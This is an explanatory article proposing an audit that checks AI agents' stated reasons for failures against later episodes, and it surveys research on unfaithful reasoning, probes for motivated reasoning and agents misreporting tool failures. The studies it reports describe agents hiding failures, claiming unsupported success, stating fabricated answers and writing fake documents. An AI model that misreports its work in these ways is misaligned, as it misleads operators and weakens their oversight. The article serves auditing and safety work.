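# Checking whether an AI agent's excuses for failures hold up in later episodes

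## What the audit checks and why one episode is not enough

A cross-episode audit checks the reasons an AI agent gives for its failures. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, over many steps to reach a goal. When an agent fails, it often gives a reason, such as a broken tool, a lack of time, or unclear instructions. The audit compares that reason, called an excuse here whether or not it is true, with the agent's behavior and results in later attempts at similar tasks.

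People hold each other to much the same standard. In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues give the example of someone who explains a choice of food by saying they prefer sausages to poultry. Listeners then expect that person to pick sausages the next time both are on offer. But a mismatch can be innocent. In another of their examples, a man praises a Fiat 500 for being small and later says he would like a Humvee. He may want a small car only because of the parking at work. Whoever checks an explanation therefore has to work out which situations it covers.

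### The late report

In a hypothetical case, a company has an agent that must file a sales report by five o'clock every Friday. The agent requests the week's figures from a data service, writes the text, builds a chart and uploads the file. One Friday it misses the deadline, and in its closing message it writes that the report is late because the data service timed out.

That Friday's work is one episode (some researchers say "trial" or "run"), a bounded attempt at a task, from its start to success, failure or stop. The episode leaves a log of the messages, the tool calls, the results that the tools returned and the state of the environment. A reader can tell from the log whether a request to the data service timed out and, from the timestamps, how long the agent waited before it tried again. Suppose the log shows that the agent spent a long stretch of the afternoon rebuilding the chart several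 times, and that one request later timed out and was retried successfully some minutes afterward.

The time-out was real, but nobody can tell from this log whether the agent would have filed by five if the service had answered at once. The delay may have made the report late, or the chart may have already used up the afternoon, so that the report would have been late anyway.

Checking the agent's words against its log is still worth doing. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking each intention an agent states to the matching action and tool output, and flagging any mismatch. That would expose a claimed time-out that never happened, provided the log is complete. But *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on holding agent systems to account, reports that current monitoring tools often miss retries and error paths or record them poorly, so a time-out missing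 from the log may still have happened.

Finding the cause of a failure is harder, and better logging isn't enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript, however carefully, cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. They point out that researchers define the decisive error counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, but some then have a model guess that step from the transcript without running the correction. A survey, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), similarly distinguishes finding where a failure began from explaining it or showing that a proposed fix would work.

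### Replay, and why later episodes are still needed

The most direct test would be a replay, running the episode again from a saved point with one thing changed. For Friday's report, this would mean restoring the state just before the request, letting the service answer, and checking whether the report goes out by five. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes such a protocol for agents in deterministic simulated environments. The software restores the state just before a chosen action, substitutes a different action, and lets the same agent continue. It does this five times, then does the same with the agent's original action left in place as a placebo, because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck.

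Outside a simulation, restoring an earlier state is often impossible. Nobody can return a live data service to the condition it was in last Friday. Even in a simulation, a restored state can be less faithful than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the stream of random numbers, which determines when the next tool failure comes and so matters for checking an excuse about a time-out. Saving the position removed every divergence. It's unclear how much such divergence matters in practice, because a fixed script rather than a model made the choices in this experiment, and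 the final task result never changed.

Later episodes are probably the evidence most operators will have. The reporting agent runs every week, and the data service is slow in some weeks and quick in others. The most useful later episodes are matched episodes, which resemble the failed one except in the factor the agent blamed. A Friday with the same workload and a responsive data service is a matched episode for the late report. If the agent keeps missing the deadline on Fridays like that, the time-out starts to look like a poor explanation.

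### How an excuse becomes an instruction

A wrong excuse matters more when it carries over from the agent's closing message into later episodes. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model reads the log of a failed attempt and the verdict on it, then writes a short diagnosis and a suggestion for next time. The program stores this note in the agent's memory, the text that carries over from one episode to the next, and the agent reads it before trying again. The memory usually holds one to three notes, and the model itself does not change. Agents using this method completed 130 of 134 text-based household tasks over repeated attempts. *Reflexion* lists the method's dependence on the model's ability to evaluate itself as a disadvantage.

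A note of this kind is a lesson, and its value depends on how well it diagnoses the failure. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of lesson with plain retrying, in which the agent tries again with no memory of the failure. Across three models and two benchmarks, Reflexion's lessons raised the success rate in four of six settings and lowered it in two. On a simulated shopping site, one small model (GPT-5.4 nano) solved 55% of its tasks within six attempts with lessons and 39% without. Another, GLM-4.7-FlashX, solved 46% with lessons and 50% without. *VRL-Bench* attributes the lower success rates to the problem that a failed run "does not determine a unique repair", so a lesson based on an incomplete diagnosis can keep the agent on a wrong approach that it might have abandoned in a fresh attempt.

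Commercial products now work on the same principle. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and revises its memory, either automatically or after a person approves the changes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a change log that lets developers trace each memory to the agent and session it came from. An auditor can use this log to find the episode behind a lesson, but it doesn't show whether the lesson is true.

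In the late-report case, the agent might store the lesson "The data service is unreliable on Fridays, so request the figures on Thursday." This is good advice if the time-out caused the delay. But if the chart caused it, the agent will build its report on figures that lack a day's sales and may well be late again.

### Four kinds of wrong reason

Suppose evidence from later Fridays suggests that a time-out did not cause the failure. That alone would not show that the agent lied, because a wrong reason can arise in at least four ways.

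A wrong excuse may be an honest mistake, where the agent looked for the cause and picked the wrong one. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated gene networks with one hidden fault each. The agents could run experiments, then had to name the fault before proposing a treatment. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty to health but named the right fault in only 55% of them. This is possible because a change further down the network can compensate for a fault that the agent has not found. Lack of evidence was usually not the problem. Across the seven models tested, in the networks where experiments could separate the rival causes, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

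(The same result is a warning about success. If the reporting agent moves its request to Thursday and then files on time, the time-out has not thereby become the cause of the earlier delay. The agent may simply have gained a day.)

An agent may also invent a reason, for example by reporting a time-out that never happened. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) documents agents that stored such inventions as lessons and kept acting on them.

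The excuse may also be a rationalisation, a plausible reason that did not in fact cause the action or outcome it is used to justify. In the example, the time-out did happen, but the chart caused the failure. Some evidence suggests that agents tend to make such excuses. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports that their explanations of failure mirror a known human pattern, in which the person who acted blames the situation and an onlooker blames the person.

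A lie requires more than any of these. The agent must have had a different account available and given the false one in order to mislead. For example, an agent may be lying if it attributes the delay to the chart in its working notes but blames the data service in its message to the manager.

A cross-episode audit can show that a reason failed without showing whether it was an honest mistake, a rationalisation, an invention or a lie. An agent that made an honest mistake and one that rationalised could write the same sentence above the same log, and their later episodes could also look identical. The log alone may expose an invention, but showing that the agent lied takes other evidence, because repeated failures, such as late reports, don't establish intent. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse the agent of deception. For many other purposes it matters little,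 because a false lesson in memory does the same damage whatever its origin.

### Five steps and four verdicts

The audit starts from a missed goal, meaning a goal that someone set for an episode and the agent did not reach, whether or not the agent reports it. From there it has five steps:

1. Record the missed goal and the stated reason, in the agent's own words.
2. Predict what later episodes should look like if the reason is true, and what would count against it.
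3. Compare the prediction with later episodes, using matched ones where they exist.
4. Judge whether the reason held up. The judge may be a person or another model.
5. Act on the result, for instance by deleting a lesson from memory or repairing the data service.

The order matters. An auditor who writes the prediction after seeing the results will find that almost any reason fits them.

The judge gives each reason one of four verdicts. A reason is supported if later episodes went as it predicted and a rival explanation would have predicted something else. It is contradicted if they went against the prediction under conditions that tested it fairly. It is not yet tested if the prediction is clear but the right conditions have not come up, for example because the data service has timed out on every Friday since. It is untestable if no later episode could count against it, as with "Conditions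 were difficult that day," which predicts nothing about any other day. Neither "not yet tested" nor "untestable" means false, but a judge with only two verdicts to choose from would be pushed into treating both as false.

### What researchers have tested so far

The full procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts separately, but as of early December 2026, no published study appears to apply all five steps to an agent's own excuses.

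Some work records agents' reasons for giving up but does not check them in later episodes. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) had agents choose, at each of 20 steps, between a small reward now and a larger one for waiting to the end. They sorted 13,780 of the reasons that agents wrote just before giving up. Impulse or craving accounted for 37%, and weighing costs and benefits for 34%. They treat these reasons as self-reports and do not claim that they are causes.

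*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent diagnose its own finished run. For every error, the agent must cite a step and quote from it, so that a program can check the quotation against the log. This confirms that the quoted text is in the log, which is easier than showing that the error caused the failure. To address causation, the paper estimates which types of error tend to accompany failure over many attempts at the same tasks, and uses those estimates to set penalties in training. Because the estimates are averages over types of error, they don't establish whether a particular error caused a particular run to fail.

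*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do after a wrong diagnosis. It uses 40 simulated robot tasks, each with an obstacle that is hard to see, such as a lock that opens only anticlockwise. In 51% of the attempts where the GPT and Opus models missed the hidden cause, they blamed slips of movement and adjusted speed, force or distance. Revealing the cause raised the recovery rate of Claude Opus 5.5 from 43% to 93%, so wrong diagnoses had been preventing many recoveries. The experimenters knew the true cause because they had planted it, but a manager who receives a late report from an agent has no known cause to check the agent's explanation against.

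*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the whole audit. A model studies a failed run and proposes what the agent did wrong and what condition triggered it. The system then builds new "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change the surroundings, such as the subject matter or the file format. It runs the same agent on them, and a model judges whether the error recurs. If at least three siblings are tested, an error that recurs in two thirds or more of them counts as agent behaviour, one that recurs in none counts as task-specific, and anything in between counts as weak. Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 20 met the standard for agent behaviour, 26 were weak, 48 were task-specific, and 25 had too few siblings for a result. Few explanations met the standard even though a capable model had drawn them from the full log, but an error that never recurs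 may still have caused the original failure.

ProbeAgent tests explanations that come from the analysing model, whereas the proposed audit tests those given by the agent that failed. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks also keep the suspected cause and vary everything else, but checking an excuse about a time-out requires episodes without the time-out. An agent that files late every week would be late in every sibling task with a time-out, even if the time-out made no difference.

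## How reliable the reasons language models give are

Agents' excuses need checking because language models sometimes give reasons that did not drive their behavior. The evidence that they do this is strong, but most of it comes from models answering exam questions. Much less of it concerns agents explaining their own failures, so it's hard to say how often an excuse like the one about the data service is wrong.

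### Planting a cause

Anyone who checks an explanation usually faces the problem that nobody knows the true cause. Hint experiments get around this by planting one. Researchers add a cue that favors one answer to a question, then look for the cue in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran such an experiment on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 498 multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

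1. Ask the question without a hint, and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes this answer, and another says that the grading key expects it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have a judge, in this case another model, read the reasoning in those cases and decide whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

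Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question but switches to D when told that a professor favors D. If its reasoning argues for D from the chemistry and never mentions the professor, it has left out what changed its answer. This is a rationalization, and the experimenter can recognize it only because the first run shows the model's answer without the hint.

*CRoS* (2026) counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, and uses free-form answers so that the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance. A model may also answer the same question differently on two tries, whether or not it sees a hint. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) therefore samples 200 or 500 answers per question with each hint and as many without, to estimate how much the hint changes the odds of an answer.

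### How often models admit the hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used the order of the answer options to hint at an answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option the order favored and never mentioned the order, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, newer models that write long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

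Young's rates from March 2026 are higher. Hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 54% of those that cited a professor. The lowest rate for any kind of hint, 36%, was for one telling the model that it had chosen this answer itself in an earlier conversation. This hint closely resembles what an agent sees when it reads its own lessons from memory, although the experiment did not test agents with memory.

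These rates depend on the wording of the hint and the strictness of the judge, as well as on the model, so they don't show that models became honest within a year. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the first study and 75% in the second. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Within Young's study, a second method of judging the same cases gave 83% instead of 70%.

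### When the cue comes from a tool

Newer figures, from August 2026, come from a situation closer to an agent's. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with a clue to what the user would like to hear, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The clue was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers took the answers that followed the user's preference and measured how often the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer.

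All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came through a tool than when the same text came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. They don't seem to have simply missed the clues, since in a separate test of 11 of the models, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time.

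Asking for better reporting gave uneven results. Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, then measured how often models followed a clue without recording the decision. The gap in this rate between tool clues and user clues narrowed on seven models and widened on four. But on four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because models followed the user's clues without recording it more often. An operator who tells an agent to be frank about causes therefore shouldn't assume that the instruction has worked.

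The reporting agent learns about time-outs and deadlines through its tools, so this is the hint experiment most relevant to its excuses. It still differs from the case of a late report, because the experimenters wrote the tool call themselves and each test was a single question about opinions, with no goal that the model could fail to meet. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main gaps, so the exact rates are less reliable than the comparisons.

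There is also some evidence that written reasoning can be reliable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it probably can't work through a long calculation that way. This is a reason to put some trust in the notes an agent writes while it works. It is a weaker reason to trust an excuse, because the agent explains a missed deadline after the work is over, when it doesn't need a correct explanation to finish anything.

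### What the final message leaves out

An operator who reads only the agent's final message may see even less. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "grader." On average, such words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports the same pattern across 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, and only in its answer in 0.5%.

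Young's interpretation is that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. Another possibility is that they leave it out because the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced it, and short answers leave out most things. An agent that has to explain why a report was late might well mention more. Where an operator can get the reasoning, it is still worth reading alongside the closing message, because the two can contain different explanations of the same decision.

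### Signs of rationalisation inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of relying on what it writes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, small predictors that read these activations, to detect motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for an answer that it adopted for some other reason. They tested three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B) on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (many academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (science) and CommonsenseQA. They hinted at an answer with an expert's opinion, an answer that the model had supposedly already given, or a tag marking the correct choice.

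When a model picks the hinted answer, it may have followed the hint, or it might have picked that answer anyway. The written reasoning can look the same in both cases. Mirtaheri and Belkin distinguished them by checking what the model answered without the hint, and trained the probes on the resulting labels. For the expert and tag hints, they also removed every response whose reasoning contained the words "hint," "expert" or "metadata," so that the text would contain few clues to which case it was.

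The probes predicted motivated reasoning before the model had written any of it, with AUC scores between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random non-motivated one, so guessing scores 50%. On the narrower task of separating motivated answers from ones the model would have given anyway, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small model that read the complete reasoning. Probes that read the activations at the end of the reasoning beat GPT-5 nano, by a clear margin on Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one on Llama.

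Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to recover which answer the hint had favored. In one set of tests on Qwen, where the reasoning text never mentioned the hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, near chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it reaches an answer.

This makes it harder to dismiss the hint results as careless reporting, since the model's internals already show some sign of the coming rationalisation before it writes the first word. But scores of 65% to 82% are too low to settle an individual case, and GPT-5 nano is a weak reader to compare the probes with. The method also needs access to the model's internals and a large set of labeled examples, and an operator who uses a model through a company's servers usually has neither. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that it is an open question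 whether the probes would work outside multiple-choice questions with planted hints.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that it can induce self-justifying reasoning when later instructions conflict with what the training rewarded.

### Whether models excuse themselves in particular

A model may leave out a hint for reasons other than protecting itself. People often credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances, which is called self-serving bias. The split mentioned earlier, in which actors blame the situation and onlookers blame the person, is called the actor-observer asymmetry. If agents share these tendencies, an operator should be more suspicious of "the data service timed out" than of "I spent too long on the chart."

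*Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, from April 2026, describes the most direct test. GPT-5.1 wrote 200 short records of failed tasks with deliberately ambiguous causes, half involving a user and an agent and half involving two agents. In one record, an agent is asked to clean up some code and deletes functions that look unused. The request was vague, but the agent could have asked what it meant. Six models read each record twice, once after being told that they had done the work themselves and once after being told that another agent had. Each time, they had to choose between an internal cause, such as faulty logic, and an external one, such as vague instructions.

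Adding up the paper's categories gives the percentage of records in which each model chose an external cause:

| Model | User and agent: "your work" | User and agent: "another's work" | Two agents: "your work" | Two agents: "another's work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 | 57 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 63 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15 | 4 | 61 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45 | 20 | 65 | 39 |
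| QwQ-32B | 23 | 8 | 68 | 47 |

All six models blamed outside causes more often when the prompt told them that the work was theirs, by 4 to 26 percentage points. But when the other party was a human user, every model still blamed the agent in most records, even when told that it was that agent. GPT-5.1 did so in 95 of 100. If its behavior in this test carries over to real work, an agent built on it might be more inclined to take the blame from a user than to make excuses.

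This result may not carry over to agents that did the work themselves, because these models were only told in the prompt that they had done it. The records also have no true cause, so if a model's verdict changes with its role, we can tell that the model is inconsistent but not which verdict is wrong.

The same paper has a second experiment in which the true cause is known. Its tasks are questions about financial reports and databases, where one stage fetches the evidence and the next works out the answer. A wrong answer has an external cause if the evidence was incomplete, and an internal cause if the answering agent had sufficient evidence. Three open-weight models diagnosed records of another model's attempts, and they chose the right label (external cause, internal cause or no error) in only 34% to 53% of cases. Diagnosis is evidently hard for these models even when the failures are not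 their own. The paper also tests the effect of roles here, but it does so by telling the model to be a defensive executor or a critical observer, so a shift in blame under the defensive role is mostly evidence that the model follows instructions.

Models may also have a general way of explaining failure, regardless of who failed. In *Talent or Luck?*, a study of demographic bias, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) gave three models short descriptions of people who succeed or fail, such as a student who fails a programming class, and asked them to choose effort, ability, difficulty or luck as the explanation. The researchers report that when a person was described alone, the models tended to credit success to the person and blame failure on circumstances.

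The explanations varied by model. Aya-Expanse-8B tended to explain both success and failure by difficulty and luck, while Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B relied most on effort. When the description included a second person who had also failed, all three models blamed the first person more. These results are about people described to the models, so they can't show whether a model excuses its own failures. They suggest that the choice of model and how someone describes a failure can shift blame in either direction, even when the model isn't protecting itself.

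### Explaining actions known to be wrong

A model may also produce an excuse simply because someone asked for a reason. In a test from September 2026, reported in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran had language models explain the moves of a separate program that tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. They picked moments when the program had moved in the wrong direction even though its own planner rated a move the other way as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong move in 16 of 20 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19 of 20. The explanations quoted the figures correctly but presented the mistake as a way to save costs, smooth out demand or follow the forecast.

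These rates are rough because each model had only 20 cases. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 is 58% to 92%, and the difference between the models could easily be chance. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. Raval and colleagues report that they didn't log how they selected the cases, and that they wrote down the formal criterion for a wrong move only after running the experiment.

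The most instructive weakness is the prompt. Raval and colleagues asked the models to explain why the program chose its action, which presupposes a good reason, and told them to focus on practical implications, "not the math." They did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fit the data, so nobody knows how many of the justifications the models would still have given. They defend their wording as the kind that operators use. That seems plausible, and people ask about missed goals in the same way. A manager who asks "Why was the report late?" is asking for a cause, and a model may supply a likely one whether or not it has any evidence for it. But the models in this test were explaining another system's mistakes, so the result is evidence that they readily justify actions, and only weak evidence about whether they excuse their own failures.

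### From hints to excuses

These figures don't measure how often agents give false excuses in general. In Young's results, the rate depends on which runs are counted. The reasoning failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer, and those failures make up about 10% of all runs with a written hint. Neither percentage is the chance that an agent whose report is late has named the wrong cause, and no experiment here followed agents through real tasks and compared their excuses with known causes. Operators have good reason to check an important excuse before acting on it, but they can't use these figures to decide how much to doubt it beforehand.

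Hint experiments also detect a different error from the one an auditor usually looks for. They show that models leave out causes, whereas the auditor is checking whether a stated cause is true. The reporting agent could be right that the time-out delayed it and still have left out the chart. Testing the stated cause requires a matched episode. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a similar test for written reasoning. The tester writes a new prompt that changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning, and checks whether the model behaves as the reasoning implied.

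## Recording missed goals and the reasons given for them

The first step of the audit is to record each missed goal and the reason the agent gives for it. In recent tests, agents left out a large share of their failures, so an operator who relies on the agent's reports can miss many of them. It's safer to write down the goal and the test for success before the episode starts, then check the result in the environment before reading the agent's account.

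### Fixing the goal in advance

The goal "File the sales report by five" is too vague to check reliably. The agent might upload a report at 4:58 that covers only four days, or put a complete one in the wrong folder. A program could instead test whether, by five o'clock, the shared folder contains a report whose total matches the week's sales in the company's database. It can run that test without reading the agent's explanation. If the operator decides what counts as success only after reading the explanation, a persuasive one can change the standard.

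Researchers who test agents often settle such details before a trial begins. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent keeps aircraft maintenance records and must fetch an inspection document from a web address that returns an error. Before any agent attempts the task, its designers write down the facts (nobody has verified the maintenance), the honest reports the agent could give, and the log entries a judge will need. They also note that a failed download doesn't by itself establish deception. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of broken tools, sampled 24 tasks from 312 suitable ones and froze the set before any trial ran, so the researchers couldn't later drop tasks whose results they disliked.

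### Failures that agents don't notice

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. In each test run, they set one of nine faults, such as a time-out or a refused permission, to occur when the agent made a particular tool call. They compared the agent's final answer with the known correct one. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents answered correctly in 45.6% and stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%. The other 37.1% were "honest failures," in which the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

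About a third of the failures (17.3 out of 54.4) came with a confident answer. The share was half for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about a sixth for DeepSeek-V4. An audit that relied on admissions would miss at least these failures, and probably more, because an agent that stops without answering counts as an honest failure but hasn't admitted anything.

The type of fault made a large difference. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are percentages of runs. The last column, calculated from them, is the percentage of failures in which the agent stated a wrong answer as fact.

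| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest failure | Wrong answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 40 | 38 | 22 | 63 |
| Malformed output | 56 | 16 | 28 | 37 |
| Time-out | 60 | 15 | 25 | 37 |
| Network error | 58 | 14 | 28 | 33 |
| Not found | 59 | 11 | 30 | 27 |
| Script error | 56 | 11 | 33 | 25 |
| Login required | 33 | 13 | 53 | 20 |
| Permission denied | 7 | 15 | 78 | 16 |
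| Database locked | 55 | 6 | 39 | 14 |

Partial data is the worst case because the tool call appears to succeed. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases like this, where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. In an experiment, they kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents stated a wrong answer in 35% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

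If the data service sends the reporting agent four days of sales without an error message, the agent will probably file its report by five and claim success. It gives no excuse because it detected no problem, so only the comparison with the sales database reveals the missed goal. Telling the agent to be honest doesn't solve this. When Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction never to invent a value, wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial.

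This also biases the excuses an auditor collects. Agents are more likely to admit failures that come with a clear error message, and excuses that cite such a message are easier to confirm. Even if most of the collected excuses turn out to be true, the auditor can infer little from them about failures the agent gave no excuse for.

### Failures that agents see and leave out

Agents also misreport failures that are recorded in the text they're given. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 tasks in which a tool has already failed. The model reads the user's request and the record of the failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed test run, and only has to write the reply. Human scorers read 3,600 replies from six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of the replies claimed a success that the evidence didn't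 support.

The rates behind that average varied widely across requests. In the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested, the rate was 85% when the request forced a choice between answers, and close to zero when the request was neutral or merely urgent. The tasks differed in content as well as wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the forced choice. Still, it suggests that agents often hide a failure because the request gives them no way to report one.

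Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, found more direct evidence of this. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in five types of sabotaged environment. Averaged over the models, the main results were:

- When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents neither reported the problem nor disclosed where their answer came from in 62.5% of cases.
- When agents had to download a document and then analyze it, but had no download tool, 72% of their replies didn't report the failure. In 22% of cases the agent wrote a fake document and saved it as though it had downloaded it.
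- When the document didn't exist at all, the figures were 61% and 45%.

In many of the tasks with local files, the agent had to pick one of several options or fill in a fixed data structure. Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models, and the rate of unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. An operator's report template that has fields for figures but none for problems may therefore cause some unreported failures. Explicit instructions to report anomalies also helped, but the same three models still failed to report them in 25% to 50% of cases.

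Guo and colleagues count any report that makes a run look more successful than it was as "upward deception," so their rates don't establish intent to mislead. Some of their logs show that the agent had the relevant information. In one, the agent searched a file for a drug dose, printed "Dose found: None," and then reported a specific dose. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

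Evidence from October 2026 is mixed on that point. Xu and colleagues tested nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was neutral, and the other added pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. A model judged whether each run was deceptive, and it agreed with human annotators on 97% of a sample of 100. In the tool-use tasks, the average rate of deception was about 10% in the neutral version and 51% in the other. In long tasks whose facts changed partway through, the rate was 31% in the neutral version and 87% in the other.

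The higher figures need some care because the sentence added in the aircraft maintenance task, "Users can't review the files; just return the download location," comes close to asking for a false report. The neutral rates are a better guide to ordinary use, and most of them are low for short tool-use tasks. But in the long tasks, four of the nine models were deceptive in more than half of the neutral runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol was deceptive in only 1.5%.

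These four studies count different things, so it would be a mistake to pool them into one rate. A model that admits failures in one setting may also not do so in another. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate of false success in Zhu and colleagues' ordinary-prompt test, at 6%, but the highest rate of fabricated answers in Kaynar and colleagues' test, at 26%. It only had to write a reply about a known failure in Zhu and colleagues' test, whereas it had to do the whole task in Kaynar and colleagues' test.

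### What to keep for each missed goal

A record for the audit needs at least the following fields, filled in here for the late report:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | File the week's sales report by 5 p.m. on Friday |
| Success test | Report in the shared folder by 5 p.m., with a total that matches the sales database |
| Result | Report arrived at 5:40 p.m. with the correct total |
| Stated reason, word for word | "The report is late because the data service timed out." |
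| When and how the agent gave it | In its closing message at 5:41 p.m., unprompted and before any feedback |
| Tool events | Every call with its start time, end time and result, including the time-out, the retry and each rebuild of the chart |
| Memory before and after | The lessons the agent read at the start, and any it wrote or changed afterward |
| Model and prompt version | Exact model name, instructions and list of tools |

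The result should be a plain statement of what happened, without a diagnosis. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs into categories of behavior, such as drifting from the goal or retrying in a loop, and the models agreed on only 67% of them. The same models agreed on 94% when they compared the final answers with the known correct ones.

The exact words of the reason matter because a paraphrase can change the claim. "The data service timed out" implies that the agent will meet the goal in later episodes when the service is quick. If someone shortens the reason to "data problems," it will fit almost any later episode. If the agent gave no reason, the operator should record that. The operator can ask for one afterward but should keep the question with the answer, since the question's wording can prompt the agent to guess.

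The tool events should include calls that worked, because a log of errors alone would leave out the chart, which is the rival explanation in this example. The memory field shows whether a later excuse is independent of the first. An agent that starts the next Friday by reading "The data service is unreliable on Fridays" may blame the service again because of that note. If the operator switches to a new model in the meantime, an improvement on later Fridays may have nothing to do with the data service.

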